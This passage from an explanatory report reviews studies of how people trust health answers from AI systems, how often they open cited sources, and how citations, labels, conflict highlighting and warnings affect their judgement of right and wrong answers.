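*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) measured trust in true and false health information separately. The study showed 405 people in Poland four short texts. The two true texts said that vitamin C supplements don't prevent infections and that a warm foot bath can help with a fever. The two false ones promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Each person saw all four as online articles, as conversations with ChatGPT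 or as forum posts, and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

| Format | True texts | False texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| AI conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

People gave the true texts nearly the same credibility rating in every format. They found the false texts more credible in AI conversations and forums, so the gap between true and false texts was smaller there.

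The researchers didn't vary citations, so these results can't show whether links would widen or narrow the gap. They also don't isolate the effect of conversation, because the articles had a photograph and the forum posts had voting buttons and a username that suggested health expertise. The study used only four texts, and most participants were women. But the results show why average trust is a poor measure. Across all the texts, articles averaged 2.67 and AI conversations 2.82, which was not a significant difference, even though readers of the AI conversations were much worse at telling true from false.

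In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI. Its answers could be right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links. Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations made them more likely to accept both.

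This is the best evidence that links help people judge an answer, but it may not apply to health questions. One question in the team's earlier interviews was whether Paris has hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo, which readers can check on a web page. Readers who can't evaluate stem cell research can rarely tell from a web page whether an answer about it is right.

Doctors can evaluate more of a health answer than most readers can, but even they had trouble. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then read an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites textbooks, guidelines and case reports. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6%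 after using CORA.

The sources gave the doctors useful information. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of three doctors thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But apparent support also made CORA's mistakes more persuasive.

| Situation | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
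| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors benefited overall because CORA was usually right when they disagreed with it. If a worse assistant were wrong in half of such disagreements, then at the rates in the table, 100 right and 100 wrong answers with apparent support would lead to 77 corrections and 65 new mistakes. Without apparent support, the same answers would lead to 34 corrections and only 8 new mistakes. These figures are rough because the doctors were right and CORA wrong in just 48 cases. All the doctors saw citations, so the study can't show how they would have done without any.

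The parent could make the same mistake as the doctors. If an answer calls the infusions safe and links to the clinic's page, the parent might open it, find the same claim there and take it as confirmed.

### How often do people open the sources?

The best data on clicks come from 900 US adults who shared their browsing for March 2025. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that they clicked on a source in an AI summary in 1% of their visits to search pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

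Google objected that the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). The method does have limits, since the researchers reran the searches in April, when the summaries may have differed from those some people saw, and counted clicks on only the first three sources. But even if people clicked on sources five times as often as the study found, they would have done so in only 5% of visits.

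Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). People still clicked less on pages with AI summaries after the team accounted for the wording of each search and for individual habits, but the team stresses that this doesn't prove the summaries were the cause. Agarwal and Sen provide better evidence of cause from a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users, described in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). They found that AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results.

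These figures cover every kind of search, including those where people have little reason to check the source, such as looking up a shop's opening hours. People may open sources more often when their health is at stake. The layout probably matters too, since Google may hide the sources on a phone until the user taps "Show more".

A small study suggests that many people don't check citations even when asked to judge an answer's accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI assistants. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. None of the paper's example questions was about health.

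For health advice, the evidence is self-reported. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people online, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 said they had cross-checked the information and 30 said they had followed the advice. Because the sample is so small, the true share who cross-check could be anywhere from about 11% to 30%. The rates of cross-checking and following advice were both lower for chatbots than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media, so some people who didn't check may have ignored the advice.

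### Labels, quoted passages, visible disagreement and warnings

If few people open sources, designers can put more of the information readers need in the answer itself. Several experiments have tested this approach or similar ones. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) studied labels, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied warnings.

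| Design | Nearest test | Subject | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Landrum and colleagues: a label for the adviser | Diet, chest pain and egg freezing | Credibility, and whether a fictional patient should follow the advice |
| Quoted passages | Chanda and colleagues: cited sources shown with the answer | Skin conditions | Doctors' answers to medical questions |
| Visible disagreement | Li and Aral: colored highlighting | Nine public issues, including vaccines | Reported trust and willingness to share |
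| Warning | Zhou and colleagues: descriptions of specific risks | Health advice from chatbots | Reported trust and confidence |

Of these four studies, only the test with doctors measured medical decisions, and those doctors were answering test questions rather than treating real patients. None of the four followed patients to see what they did about their own health.

Landrum and colleagues asked 1,502 US adults to rate advice labeled as coming from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the advice more credible when the label named a human nurse. But whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as the label, and sometimes more. People gave lower ratings to accurate advice that surprised them, especially about chest pain. A parent who thinks it's common sense that stem cells repair the brain might therefore believe the clinic's claim despite the label "sells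 this treatment".

Labels can also have opposite effects on different readers. People more skeptical of medicine rated the human nurse as less competent and the AI nurse as more competent. A "government agency" label could similarly lower trust in the regulator's page among parents who distrust officials. The experiment labeled the adviser, not the pages an answer cites, so both predictions need testing.

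Quoting a passage beside each claim saves the reader a click. The results with CORA suggest that this would help when the passage is sound and make things worse when it seems to support a wrong answer. But the doctors had to rate every source, whereas an ordinary reader could skip the passages. A quotation from the clinic's page would also need a label saying who sells the treatment.

Li and Aral highlighted statements in answers much as Gemini's double-check feature did, using orange for possible conflicts and, in some versions, green for support. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and the effect was significant for vaccines and healthcare. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange highlighting than for those with both colors.

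Those reductions may be appropriate, since the orange statements had conflicting evidence online. But clinics could exploit the highlighting by publishing pages that contradict the regulator. People who saw highlighting spent about five seconds less on each page, so the highlighting doesn't seem to have prompted them to investigate.

Zhou and colleagues tested warnings about AI with 500 participants. Of these, 116 saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", and 384 read cards that described specific risks, each with an example of a faulty health conversation. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with ChatGPT. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 among people who saw the usual line and 2.73 among those who read the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about AI risks in general.

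The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use AI for health. Confidence was 3.97 with the usual line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. In their comments, many people said they would verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. One of them wrote that some responses had seemed fine "before it was pointed out what was wrong with them".

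Every group got a warning of some kind, so the experiment can't show whether the usual warning has any effect. It also measured trust in chatbots generally, not in right and wrong answers separately. A warning that lowers trust in everything could lead a parent to dismiss a correct statement about infections. A more specific message might be more useful, such as "This page belongs to a company that sells the treatment. Ask a doctor who doesn't work for it." Researchers could test this by giving parents right and wrong answers, with and without the message, and asking what they would do next.

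### Checking on other people's behalf

Links can protect people who never click them, because those who do may notice mistakes and report them. Suppose 20,000 people see an overview with the same mistake, and 1% of them open a source. If one in twenty of those 200 notices the mistake, ten people could report it to a charity or a journalist. Specialists can check sources more thoroughly. A link in an overview let Bupa discover that Google had cited a copy of its vaping article. Agnoli and colleagues could compare overviews with their sources only where Google had named the sources.

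This defense of citations is strongest when everyone gets the same answer. If the text and links change from one search to the next, the ten people who noticed the mistake may have seen an answer that others never saw. The company also has to learn of the mistake and correct it for every wording of the question. When Google removed its overviews for two searches about liver tests, a similar search still produced an overview at first.

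Links can also make the cited page look more trustworthy. A parent who sees the clinic listed beside the regulator may assume the software has vetted both, and one click then leads to a page that takes bookings. Leaving the clinic out would avoid this, but it would hide where the claim of safety came from. An assistant could instead name the clinic, quote its claim and say that it sells the infusions, without linking to its site. Journalists and regulators could still find the page, but the parent would have to search for it to make a booking.
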